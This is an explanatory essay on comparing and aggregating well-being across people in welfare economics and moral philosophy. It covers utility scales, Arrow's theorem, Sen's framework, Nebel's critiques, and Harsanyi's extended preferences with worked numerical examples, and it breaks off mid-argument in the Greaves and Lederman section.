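# Comparing and Aggregating Well-Being Across People: Harsanyi, Sen, Roemer and the Debate in Moral Philosophy and Welfare Economics

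## What does it mean to compare people's well-being and add it up?

Interpersonal comparison of well-being means comparing how well different people's lives go, or comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Aggregation means combining such comparisons into an overall judgement of which outcome is better. Moral philosophers study both, and so do welfare economists, who ask which policies are better as well as what effects they have. Taxes, road schemes, trade reforms and hospital budgets help some people and harm others, so anyone who defends one of them has compared and aggregated well-being, explicitly or implicitly.

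Suppose a government must choose between two policies. Policy X gives Ann a well-being of 10 and Bob 2. Policy Y gives Ann 6 and Bob 5. The sum is 12 under X and 11 under Y, so anyone who wants the largest total picks X. Anyone who cares most about the worst-off person picks Y, because that person has 5 under Y and only 2 under X. Both sides accept these figures, so their disagreement so far is about values.

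If we double Bob's numbers, he has 4 under X and 10 under Y, the sums become 14 and 16, and Y comes out ahead on the total as well. This should change our minds if we doubled them because we learned that the choice matters twice as much to Bob as we had thought, but not if we only switched units, as from inches to centimetres. Nebel, a philosopher at Princeton, has developed a formal framework that distinguishes these two cases, which look the same if we have only the numbers.

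### What the numbers have to mean

An ordinal scale records only order. If Ann's numbers are ordinal, 10 and 6 mean only that she is better off under X, and 100 and 1 would convey the same information. A cardinal scale also records the relative sizes of the differences. Temperature is the usual example. A change from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as big as a change from 20 to 25, and it is still twice as big in Fahrenheit, even though the two scales have different zeros and different-sized degrees.

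Separate cardinal scales for Ann and Bob are not enough to compare Ann with Bob. That requires a further kind of claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two relevant kinds. A level comparison is a claim that one person in one situation is at least as well off as another person in the same or a different situation. A unit comparison concerns changes, and in its strict form it gives the ratio between one person's gain or loss and another's. In the move from X to Y, Ann loses 4 and Bob gains 3, so the ratio is 4 to 3. After Bob's numbers are doubled, it is 4 to 6.

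Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give an example of a level comparison and of a unit comparison. Their level comparison is that the present state of the world is better for either of them than the world of ancient Rome was for the average slave there. Their unit comparison is that a donor who gives five dollars towards mosquito nets loses far less well-being than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. Most people would accept both comparisons without hesitation.

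Different rules for ranking policies need different claims, as one can check by altering the numbers and seeing which verdicts survive.

| Change to the numbers | Sum under X and Y | Minimum under X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 and 11 | 2 and 5 |
| Double Bob's | 14 and 16 | 4 and 6 |
| Add 10 to Bob's | 22 and 21 | 10 and 6 |
| Take the square root of everyone's | 4.6 and 4.7 | 1.4 and 2.2 |

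Adding 10 to Bob's numbers doesn't change which policy has the higher sum, because the difference between X and Y stays the same for each person. But it does change which policy has the higher minimum, from Y to X, because Bob is no longer the worse-off person under either policy. Ranking by the minimum therefore requires level comparisons, which ranking by the sum does not. Taking the square root of every number preserves who is better off than whom but shrinks large numbers more than small ones, so Y keeps the higher minimum and now also has the higher sum. Ranking by the sum requires a cardinal scale and unit comparisons.

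### Reading a scale off gambles

Economists usually construct a cardinal scale for a single person from that person's choices among gambles. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the method in the 1940s, and it works like this for Ann.

1. Take the best and the worst outcome open to Ann and give them any two numbers, with the higher number for the best. Say X is her best outcome and gets 10, and some outcome W is her worst and gets 0.
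2. Offer her a choice between Y for certain and a gamble that yields X with probability p and W otherwise. If p is close to 1 she takes the gamble, and if p is close to 0 she takes Y.
3. Find the p at which she does not mind which she gets. If it is 0.6, then Y gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.
4. Do the same for every other outcome.

The result is Ann's VNM utility. This method works only if her preferences among gambles meet three conditions. First, she must be able to rank any two gambles, and her rankings must not be circular. Second, there must always be some p that makes her indifferent in step 3. Third, her preference between two gambles must stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. Given these conditions, Ann always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

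The choice of 10 and 0 was arbitrary. If u is a VNM utility for Ann, so is a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. If we had started from 212 and 32 instead, Y would have come out at 140 and Ann's choices would have been the same. The ratio between differences also stays the same. On both scales, the step from Y up to X is two thirds of the step from W up to Y.

Bob's scale comes from his gambles in the same way. Suppose his best outcome gets 10 and his worst 0. He is indifferent between Y and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of his best outcome and otherwise his worst, and between X and the same gamble with a 20 per cent chance of his best. Y then gets 5 and X gets 2. If his best outcome got 20 instead, the same choices would give Y 10 and X 4. We cannot learn from Bob's choices among gambles which set of numbers to compare with Ann's. Setting everyone's best outcome at 10 and worst at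 0 is itself a unit comparison, since it assumes that the distance from worst to best is equally large in every life.

The single-person case is also open to doubt, because Ann's answer of 0.6 may reflect how she feels about taking risks as well as how good Y is for her. Bernoulli's hypothesis is the claim that ratios of VNM utility differences are also ratios of differences in well-being. Greaves and Lederman note that the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark have contested it and the philosopher John Broome has defended it.

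### What well-being is

We have not yet defined "how well a life goes." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful as a means or admirable from the outside. Philosophers sort theories of well-being into three families, a division that the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* traces to Derek Parfit's 1984 work.

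Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, thought that the value of a pleasure depended mainly on its duration and intensity. Critics object that this would make an oyster that felt faint pleasure for long enough better off than a person who lived a full life of eighty years. John Stuart Mill tried to answer such objections by counting the quality of a pleasure as well as its duration and intensity. This complicates the scale, because someone must judge which kinds of pleasure rank higher.

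Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Greaves and Lederman mention understanding, accomplishment, deep relationships, freedom and beauty as candidates.

According to the preference-satisfaction theory, one situation is better for a person than another if the person prefers it. This simple version fails for three reasons. People have preferences about strangers' lives that have little to do with their own good. Their preferences may be circular (ice cream over pie, pie over cake, cake over ice cream). Some preferences also rest on mistakes, as when a man wants to leave home at six because he has misjudged the journey to the station. Defenders of the theory therefore count only self-regarding preferences, and only those the person would have if rational and well informed.

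Even after these repairs, comparison between people is hardest for the preference-satisfaction theory. According to Greaves and Lederman, this is because the theory provides one ranking for Emily and a separate one for Faruk, and neither ranking contains anything about the other person. Rankings of gambles add a VNM scale for each person, but each scale has its own zero and unit. A hedonist who says that Emily is better off than Faruk can point to how their experiences resemble or differ, and perhaps to their brain states. An objective list theorist can point to their circumstances. Both still have a great deal of measuring and weighing to do, but they have something to compare.

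Some economists confused the matter by using "utility" both for the satisfaction a person gets from something and for how strongly the person desired it beforehand, as Pigou (1951) complained in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*. The two differ whenever something a person wanted turns out to disappoint. Choices, including choices among gambles, are mainly evidence of desire, so comparing satisfactions requires other evidence as well.

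### How economists came to avoid comparisons

Early in the twentieth century, many English economists freely compared different people's well-being and drew egalitarian conclusions. They reasoned that the more income a person has, the less an extra pound is worth to that person. They inferred that an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility as long as production does not fall.

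Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, argued that even if each person values further pounds less and less, it does not follow that a rich man's last pound means less to him than a poor man's means to the poor man. The premise is about one person at a time, while the conclusion compares two people. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch what A does. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking does not help, because A and B may each claim the larger satisfaction and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins added that a blood test would not help either, since it would test their blood and not their satisfaction. He imagined someone from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from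 a given income as members of a lower one, a view that one could call hateful but could not refute.

Later readers have often overstated what this shows. Robbins wrote that such assumptions could never be verified "whether they are true or false", which leaves open that some are true. He was also not arguing against redistribution, which he thought one could defend on grounds of convenience or moral obligation, but not as a finding of science. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, Robbins called the practical implications of their disagreement "very slender". Still, the essay *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* reports that most economists came to share his position after the 1930s, when analysis in terms of preference orderings replaced talk of marginal utility. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem shows how little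 one can do with such orderings alone, wrote in 1951 that adding one person's utility to another's seemed to make no sense. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare*, quotes this remark and points out that by 1978 Arrow was prepared to work from the utilitarians' viewpoint.

That left the Pareto principle, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, under which an outcome is better if someone is better off and everyone else is at least as well off. The principle uses only each person's own ordering of outcomes, so rescaling anyone's numbers does not affect its rankings. A policy that gave Ann 7 and Bob 5 would be better than Y on every row of the table above. But the principle does not rank X against Y, because Ann is worse off in one and Bob is worse off in the other. Hicks (1939) acknowledged this limit in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, noting that an economy may have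 indefinitely many arrangements in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, and that these arrangements differ in how they distribute wealth.

Hicks wanted to go further without comparing people. He likened the problem to taking a temperature with a huge number of thermometers that work on different principles. Averaging their readings requires weights, and he saw no reason to choose any one set, including equal weights. (Doubling Bob's numbers is the same as giving him a weight of two.) He avoided the problem with an idea from Nicholas Kaldor, who had been thinking about the Corn Laws, the British duties on imported grain. Their repeal in 1846 helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Harrod had argued that one could call this a gain for the community only by treating the people affected as in some sense equal.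 Kaldor replied that one could call it a gain without comparing them at all, as long as the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off.

Suppose Bob would pay up to £300 to have Y instead of X, and Ann would accept the change for £200. Y passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because Bob could give Ann £250 and both would be better off than under X.

The main objection is that Bob need not pay. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, stresses that the compensation is a theoretical possibility, and quotes Kaldor's view that whether landlords should actually receive any was "a political question". If Bob does pay, the change is an ordinary Pareto improvement and the test adds nothing. If he keeps his money, Ann is worse off, and anyone who calls the change an improvement has judged that Bob's gain outweighs her loss, which is the comparison the test was meant to avoid. Greaves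 and Lederman point out that the test implicitly assumes an extra dollar makes the same difference to everyone's well-being, however rich or poor they are. Cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains and losses in money, faces the same criticism.

Hicks wrote that past reforms had mostly gone through without compensation, and that progress had left behind "a roll of victims". He advised economists to consider each reform together with some measure to compensate the losers, though he would not say that they must always receive it. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show that Pareto had been stricter. In an 1894 article, which others have cited as an early version of the compensation test, he held that compensation should count only if it was actually paid.

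The test can also contradict itself, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose one could redistribute the goods available under Y so as to leave Ann at 11 and Bob at 3. Both would then be better off than under X, so the move from X to Y passes. Suppose one could also redistribute the goods available under X so as to leave Ann at 7 and Bob at 6. Both would then be better off than under Y, so the move back passes too. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes and its reversal fails. This removes the contradiction, but a change that passes can still leave Ann worse off if nobody compensates her.

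The economist Anthony Atkinson later called such devices "avoidance strategies", and Manski agrees. Much economic work on policy now assumes comparable cardinal utilities and adds them up. This makes the calculation possible but leaves two questions open. The first is what, if anything, makes it true that Bob's gain from Y is larger or smaller than Ann's loss. The second is how to combine the gains and losses once that is settled, whether by their sum, by the position of the worst off, or in some other way.

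## What can be decided without comparing one person with another?

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any acceptable rule could use only each person's own ranking of the outcomes to settle conflicts that the Pareto principle leaves open, like the one between X and Y. The rules he considered turn a list of rankings, one for each person, into a social ordering. This ordering must rank every pair of outcomes against each other, and it may contain ties but not cycles. Arrow assumed at least two people and at least three outcomes, and he set four conditions for an acceptable rule.

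1. Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a social ordering whatever rankings people have.
2. Weak Pareto: if everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, the first ranks higher.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two outcomes depends only on how each person ranks those two.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferred outcome of any two always ranks higher, regardless of everyone else.

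Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first because its rankings can form a circle. Suppose Ann ranks three outcomes X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Cat ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Giving each outcome points for its place in each person's ranking avoids circles but fails the third condition, because whether X ranks above Y can depend on where people rank Z.

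### Why the conditions clash

To prove this for two people, suppose Ann prefers X to Y and Bob prefers Y to X. A rule must rank X higher, rank Y higher, or rank them equally.

Suppose the rule ranks X above Y when Ann prefers X and Bob prefers Y. By independence, it must do so whatever they think of other outcomes. Now let Ann rank X first, Y second and Z third, and let Bob rank Y first. The rule ranks X above Y, by assumption, and Y above Z, because both people prefer Y to Z. So it ranks X above Z. We never said how Bob ranks X against Z, so by independence the rule ranks X above Z whenever Ann does, whatever Bob thinks. Repeating the argument with the outcomes in other places shows that the rule follows Ann's preference on every pair, which makes her a dictator. If the rule had ranked Y above X at the start, the same argument would have made Bob the dictator.

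Calling X and Y equally good for society does not help. Suppose Ann ranks the outcomes X, Z, Y from best to worst, and Bob ranks them Y, X, Z. Both prefer X to Z, so X ranks above Z in the social ranking, and so does Y, because it is equal to X. Now suppose Ann ranks them Z, X, Y and Bob ranks them Y, Z, X. Both prefer Z to X, so Z ranks above X and therefore also above Y. In both cases Ann prefers Z to Y and Bob prefers Y to Z, so independence requires the same social ranking of Y and Z, but the two cases give opposite rankings.

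With more people, a similar argument shows that any group of two or more that can always get its way contains a smaller group that can too. Repeating the argument leaves one person who can always get their way.

### Sen's diagnosis

In 1970 Amartya Sen argued that these rules fail because they use too little information. A rule that uses only rankings must treat a case in which Y would ruin Ann exactly like one in which Y would mildly disappoint her. Sen proposed replacing each person's ranking with a utility function. A social welfare functional is a rule that turns a list of these functions, one for each person, into a social ordering. Arrow's four conditions can be restated with utilities in place of rankings, and they no longer conflict, since ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities meets all four.

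Independence now means that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those two outcomes. Independence, unrestricted domain and Pareto indifference are together equivalent to welfarism. Pareto indifference makes two outcomes equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. (Sen came to reject welfarism, for reasons connected with his work on capabilities.) Blackorby and Bossert (2004) defend Pareto indifference in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* by citing the philosopher Robert Goodin's suggestion that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Otherwise we might recommend changes that benefit no one.

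Infinitely many lists of utility numbers can describe the same facts equally well, though. Sen's framework therefore adds an invariance condition, which requires lists that convey the same information to produce the same social ordering. If each person's own ranking is the only meaningful information, the social ordering must stay the same when we rescale Ann's numbers by any increasing function and Bob's by another, and Arrow's conclusion then holds again.

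Arrow's impossibility also returns if each person has a cardinal scale but nothing connects the scales, as Sen showed. Blackorby and Bossert give a short proof. Under welfarism, the ranking of X against Y depends on two numbers for each person, one for each option. Suppose Ann's are 10 for X and 6 for Y. Taking square roots, which is an increasing rescaling, turns them into about 3.16 and 2.45. Multiplying by 0.178 and adding 1.38, which changes only the unit and zero, gives the same two results, because a straight line runs through any two points. So a rule that gives the same verdict after every change of zero and unit also gives it after every increasing rescaling, and it can use nothing about Ann except that she prefers X.

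Cardinal information makes a difference only when there is a third outcome to measure against, and independence forbids the use of third outcomes. One could drop independence, score each person's outcomes from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best, and add the scores. Suppose Ann's scores are 10 for X and 6 for Y, and Bob's are 2 for X and 5 for Y, so X beats Y by 12 to 11. If Bob's best outcome is no longer available, Y becomes the best one left for him, and his scores rise to 4 for X and 10 for Y while Ann's stay the same. Y now wins by 16 to 14, although X and Y are as good for Ann and Bob as they were before.

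Many people take such reversals as a reason to keep independence. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks Arrow was mistaken to impose the condition, and argues that he did so under the influence of logical positivism, the doctrine that only what observation or logic can settle is meaningful. In his view, economists then read the theorem as a disturbing paradox, and many gave up on the theory of social welfare as a dead end. But dropping independence does not remove the need to compare units of well-being between people, since setting everyone's best outcome at 10 and worst at 0 already makes such a comparison.

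### What each kind of comparison permits

If we can compare people's well-being in some way, fewer changes to the numbers count as relabelling, and more rules remain possible. The table below uses the Pareto principle and five other conditions.

- Weak Pareto is as above.
- Anonymity: exchanging people's utilities among them makes an outcome neither better nor worse.
- Separability: people who are equally well off in two outcomes have no influence on which is better.
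- Continuity: small changes in utilities never make the ranking jump.
- Minimal equity: there is at least one case in which the better off of two people loses, the worse off gains without overtaking, nobody else is affected, and the result is at least as good as before.

| Meaningful information | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Other conditions | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons between people | Any increasing rescaling, different for each person | Weak Pareto, continuity | Dictatorship |
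| Unit comparisons only | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive number, and adding a different constant for each person | Pareto, anonymity | The sum |
| Level comparisons only | The same increasing rescaling for everyone | Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity | Leximin |
| Unit and level comparisons | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive number, and adding the same constant for everyone | Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity | The sum |
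| A separate ratio scale for each person, with all numbers positive | Multiplying by a different positive number for each person | Pareto, anonymity | The product |

In 1977 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved the results for unit comparisons alone and for level comparisons alone. In 1978 Eric Maskin proved the result that uses both. Blackorby and Bossert state the results that use separability for three or more people, because with only two people separability already follows from the Pareto principle. They add that if both kinds of comparison are available and minimal equity replaces continuity, the rule must either be leximin or rank outcomes by the sum of well-being whenever the sums differ. Richer scales shared by everyone also allow rules that give more weight to gains to the worse off.

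An example with Ann and Bob shows how unit comparisons lead to the sum. Suppose X is (10, 2) and Y is (6, 5), with Ann's utility first, and add a third outcome, Z, which is (6, 6). We may add a different constant to each person's utilities without affecting any ranking, so we can subtract 6 from Ann's and 2 from Bob's. X becomes (4, 0) and Z becomes (0, 4). By anonymity these are equally good, so X is as good as Z. Z is better than Y by the Pareto principle, so X is also better than Y. X has the larger sum, but we ranked it above Y without assuming that utilities should be added.

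Level comparisons give a different result. They establish only that Bob's 2 is the lowest number, followed by his 5, Ann's 6 and Ann's 10. Any other case with its four numbers in that order must get the same verdict. The verdict cannot be a tie, because (10, 2) would then tie with both (6, 4) and (6, 5), and the Pareto principle ranks (6, 5) above (6, 4). So the rule must either always favour the pair whose numbers are closer together, as leximin does, or always favour the pair whose numbers are further apart, as a rule giving absolute priority to the best off does. Minimal equity excludes the second option.

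A ratio scale has a meaningful zero, like a scale of length or mass, so a rule may use the fact that Ann's 10 under X is five thirds of her 6 under Y. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the argument for the sum becomes an argument for the product. The product is 20 under X and 30 under Y, and it remains higher under Y whatever positive number we multiply Bob's numbers by. But the product rule fails if some lives are bad enough to have negative numbers, because two negatives multiply to a positive.

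The changes that affect the ranking by product are different from those that affect the ranking by sum. Adding 6 to both of Bob's utilities gives (10, 8) for X and (6, 11) for Y. As when we added 10, X keeps the larger sum and now has the larger minimum too. X also now has the larger product, 80 against 66. Taking the square root of all four original utilities reverses the ranking by sum, as before, but not the rankings by minimum or product.

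### Real changes and changes of unit

All these results depend on the invariance conditions. Sen noticed in 1977 that these conditions treat a real doubling of everyone's well-being the same as a halving of the unit of measurement, even though halving the unit changes only the numbers.

*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) gives an example in which two people have utilities of 40 and 70 in one outcome and 50 and 50 in another. A planner prefers the first because its sum is larger, 110 against 100. Everyone's actual well-being then falls by half, to 20 and 35 in the first outcome and 25 and 25 in the second. The planner gives priority to the worst off whenever anyone falls below some threshold, say 30, and so now prefers the second. Halving the unit of measurement then returns the numbers to 40 and 70 against 50 and 50. Both people are still just as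 badly off, so the planner should still prefer the second outcome. But the numbers are the same as in the original case, and in Sen's framework the same numbers must give the same ranking, so the planner has to prefer the first.

Their solution is to attach to each utility function a scale that fixes what its numbers mean. The Pareto and independence conditions then apply only while the scales stay fixed, and the invariance condition applies only when the scales alone have changed. This leaves much more freedom in choosing a rule.

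Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, goes further and removes the numbers. How good Ann's life is for her is not a number, just as her height is not a number, so he defines rules directly on levels of well-being and states which relations hold among those levels. In one version, Ann's levels are ordered only among themselves, and so are Bob's, which means that Ann's levels cannot be compared with Bob's. Since there are no units, stretching all of Bob's levels can only mean that Bob's life has changed. The lack of comparability therefore does not imply that a rule must ignore such changes.

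Nebel proves this with a rule adapted from the philosopher Christian List. The rule starts with a chosen level for Ann, from among her levels, and one for Bob, from among his. An outcome is better if more people are above their own chosen level. Ann's ranking breaks ties, or Bob's if she is indifferent. Suppose Ann's chosen level is just below what she gets under Y, and Bob's is between what he gets under X and the higher level he gets under Y. Then X puts only Ann above her chosen level, while Y puts both people above theirs, so Y is better even though Ann prefers X. Ann is therefore not a dictator, and the rule uses only each person's own order.

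Nebel uses an analogy to argue that counting Ann and Bob as both "above the level" does not compare them with each other. We can say that one object is cooler than the boiling point of water and another is heavier than the standard kilogram without comparing the first object's temperature with the second object's mass.

I think this answer rebuts the charge that the rule relies on hidden facts about who is better off. But a planner who used the rule would still have to choose the levels, and a different choice could make X win. The same holds for another of Nebel's rules, which needs only a separate cardinal scale for each person. Under that rule, the planner picks a reference gain for Ann and another for Bob, measures each person's gains and losses as multiples of their own reference gain, and adds them up. The planner need not claim that the two reference gains are equally good for Ann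 and Bob, but must decide to give them equal weight. This moral judgement takes the place of a comparison of well-being.

Arrow's theorem still holds, because it concerns rules that use only people's rankings of the available outcomes, and List's rule also uses where each outcome stands in relation to the chosen levels. Nebel disputes the inference from "nobody can compare Ann with Bob" to "only a dictatorship is left". The other results in the table are also mathematically valid, but their invariance conditions are now moral premises. For example, anyone who derives the sum from unit and level comparisons must accept that making everyone's life better by the same amount in both outcomes could never change which outcome is better.

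The argument that relies only on unit comparisons is weakened more than the others. It used anonymity to treat (4, 0) and (0, 4) as equally good, which assumes that Ann's 4 and Bob's 4 are the same level of well-being. If only units can be compared, there is no fact about whether they are. Nebel replaces anonymity with a condition that requires the ranking to stay the same when gains and losses of the same sizes fall to different people. This condition and the Pareto principle together imply the utilitarian ranking, but the condition comes very close to assuming that conclusion.

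Nebel considers two arguments that might still support the invariance conditions. The first is that perhaps nobody could detect a shift in everyone's well-being that preserved every relation among the levels, so a ranking that depended on such a shift would be partly unknowable. He replies that the correct ranking need not be fully knowable, and that we could still rank many outcomes by the Pareto principle and separability. The second, bolder argument is that undetectable shifts are not real differences, as some philosophers hold about a universe in which every mass has doubled. But physicists already know the laws that would make such a doubling undetectable, whereas the laws that connect well-being with the goodness of outcomes are the subject of this debate.

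He does accept that rules are simpler when they don't single out special levels, and that this counts in their favour when other things are equal. The worry about knowledge also matters more to a government than to a philosopher asking which rules are coherent, because a government cannot apply a threshold without a way to find out where it lies.

The link between information and rules can also be shown without invariance conditions. Raschka (2024), in *Essays in Welfare Economics*, starts from a single set of comparisons of well-being and never relates one list of utilities to another. He uses the Pareto principle and one equity condition for conflicts between two people. Depending on which comparisons are possible, these two conditions lead to simple majority, leximin or utilitarianism, among other rules. Majority rule is a better result than dictatorship, but it again allows circular rankings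 like the one in the example of Ann, Bob and Cat.

### What a sum of well-being requires

Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, argues that we cannot infer from comparable cardinal scales that a population has a total well-being, though utilitarians often speak of one. If two rooms are each at 2 degrees Celsius, their temperatures do not add up to 4 degrees. We can add differences in temperature, just as we can add Ann's loss of 4 to Bob's gain of 3. Adding levels requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no well-being, and calling some level zero does not give it that meaning.

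We can add lengths because we can lay two rods end to end, and the length of the result behaves like a sum. Nebel asks whether any natural way of combining lives, or parts of lives, behaves like this. The combination would have to meet five conditions, given here for rods.

1. If one rod is at least as long as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as long as the third.
2. Of any two rods, one is at least as long as the other.
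3. When we join three rods, it makes no difference to the length which two we join first.
4. Joining the same rod to each of two others does not change which is longer.
5. No rod is infinitely longer than another.

One proposal is to define the sum of two lives as the value of a single long life with two segments, one as good as the first life and the other as good as the second. The fourth condition then implies that the order of the segments never matters, yet many people think an improving life is better than a declining one. The fifth condition implies that a life with enough barely worthwhile moments would be better than any wonderful life.

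Another proposal compares whole populations. If we compare them by how good they are overall, the conditions hold only if total well-being is all that matters, which egalitarians deny. If we compare them by how much well-being they contain, we have already assumed that such amounts exist. Nebel also considers one person living many lives in succession, without memory of the earlier ones. This depends on disputed views about personal identity, and it implies that repeating a good life is always better than living it once. His last proposal combines the basic facts that make people's lives go well or badly. It avoids these problems, but it assumes that one person's life could contain independent equivalents of everyone's goods.

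Nebel concludes only that philosophers cannot take a sum of well-being for granted, not that there is none. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel (2024) studies what follows for social rankings if well-being does have the structure a sum requires.

To choose between X and Y, a utilitarian needs only to compare Ann's loss with Bob's gain, so the totals of 12 and 11 need not measure anything. The totals matter when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. If well-being has only a cardinal scale, even one shared by everyone, then the matching invariance condition and some modest assumptions imply that adding a person is an improvement exactly when that person's life is better than the average. In a world where everyone's life was horrible, it would then be good to add people whose lives were slightly less horrible. Nebel finds this unacceptable and concludes that we must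 either construct a ratio scale of well-being or give up the principle behind the invariance conditions.

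## Can comparisons be built from people's own preferences?

The sum requires unit comparisons and leximin requires level comparisons. A preference-satisfaction theory seems to supply neither, because it starts from a separate ranking for each person. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi proposed using a wider set of preferences. Ann prefers X to Y, but she may also prefer being herself under Y to being Bob under X. This is called an extended preference, meaning a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. "Being Bob" includes having Bob's tastes and values, so Ann has to consider what his life would be like with those rather than her own.

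One person's extended ranking contains level comparisons, since it puts lives lived as Ann and lives lived as Bob in a single order. If Ann also has preferences among gambles over such lives, the von Neumann-Morgenstern method turns her ranking into a single scale for everyone's lives, which also allows unit comparisons. Harsanyi needed such a scale for his impartial observer, who ranks policies as if she had an equal chance of being each person affected.

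Critics have doubted that anyone can have extended preferences. Ann knows she cannot be Bob, so it is hard to say what she would be preferring. Greaves and Lederman reply that a familiar kind of belief raises the same puzzle. The philosopher John Perry described knowing that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar, but straightening the sack in his own cart only when he realised that he was the one spilling it. He had learned which person in the world he was. Philosophers model such beliefs with pairs, each made up of a possible world and a person in it, and extended preferences can rank the same pairs. Ann's ordinary preference for X over Y becomes a preference for (X, Ann) over (Y, Ann). She cannot choose to be Bob, but people have many preferences they cannot act on. Arrow's example was a sick person who would prefer to be well even though nothing can cure them.

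### Does everyone have the same extended preferences?

If Ann would rather be herself under X than Bob under Y, and Bob has the opposite preference, their extended rankings conflict about who is better off. Harsanyi thought that such conflicts would disappear once we described the alternatives fully enough. Suppose one person prefers a life of adventure and another a quiet life. Their genes and upbringing caused this difference, in accordance with psychological laws. Harsanyi would add these causes to the description, so that both people compare an adventurous life, together with a taste for adventure and the history that produced it, with a quiet life described in the same way. He held that both would then give the same answer, because the description would include everything that could make their preferences differ.

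Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replied with his own case. He would rather be an academic, even on a British academic's terms, than a financial adviser with an adviser's tastes and pay, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He knows that he would value knowledge less as an adviser, but he values it now, and he expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. Adding the history of each person's values to the description does not remove the disagreement, because Broome would still rank the longer descriptions by the values that his own history gave him.

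He shows the mistake with a formula. Suppose a person's preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on age t:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Dividing U by t/100 gives a second function, V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e, which represents the same preferences at every age. If c is 100, e is 10 and the logarithms are to base 10, then between the ages of 20 and 50 U rises from 1.2 to 1.5, while V falls from 6 to 3. If we treated age as something the person has preferences about, we would conclude from U that the person likes getting older and from V that the person dislikes it. Neither conclusion follows, because each function represents a separate ranking for each age and no comparison between ages. Harsanyi's psychological laws would likewise give us a single function for everybody, but it would represent a different ranking for each history.

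Broome finds a second argument mixed in with the first. If Ann took on all of Bob's characteristics, nothing of Ann would remain, so that life would be exactly as good for her as it is for Bob. The same is true of anyone else who imagines being Bob. Broome accepts this, but he denies that everyone's preferences must therefore agree. Ann's preference cannot make Bob's life better or worse for him. Ann and Bob can also give different weights to knowledge and luxury without being irrational or ill-informed, since there may be no objective scale that ranks every amount of one against every amount of the other. Broome does not doubt that people can compare well-being, but he concludes that they must do so on some basis other than preferences.

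### Greaves and Lederman's trilemma

A defender could give up Harsanyi's claim and try to derive comparisons from extended preferences that differ from person to person. Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of doing so has an unacceptable result. They use a later version of Broome's example, in which Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings.

Suppose under one plan Olga and Neil both become academics, and Neil gets the better job. Under another plan both become bankers, and Olga gets the better job. Olga ranks any academic life above any banking life, and Neil does the reverse. Within each career, both prefer the better job.

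| | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Being Neil as an academic | Being Olga as a banker |
| Second | Being Olga as an academic | Being Neil as a banker |
| Third | Being Olga as a banker | Being Neil as an academic |
| Worst | Being Neil as a banker | Being Olga as an academic |

According to the ordinary preference-satisfaction theory, Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker because she prefers being an academic, and Neil is better off as a banker because he prefers being a banker. It also seems that if everyone prefers one life to another, it is the better life. Suppose everyone prefers Olga's banking life to Neil's, and Neil's academic life to Olga's. The two principles then produce a circle. Olga's academic life is better than her banking life, which is better than Neil's banking life, which is better than Neil's academic life, which is better than Olga's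 academic life.

Harsanyi's principle of acceptance would prevent this, because it requires anyone who ranks lives lived as Neil to follow Neil's own ranking of them. He defended it as a form of consumers' sovereignty, the idea that a person's interests depend on that person's preferences and not on what others think is good for them. But Olga can fully respect Neil's right to choose banking and still prefer that, if she were Neil, she would be an academic.

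On the first horn of the dilemma, being rational and informed means only having consistent preferences and knowing the relevant facts. Olga can then keep her ranking, and the principle of acceptance is false. The theory must therefore sometimes count one life as better for Neil even though he prefers another. A defender could instead drop the rule about unanimity, but if preferences determine well-being, it would be odd for a life that everyone prefers to be no better.

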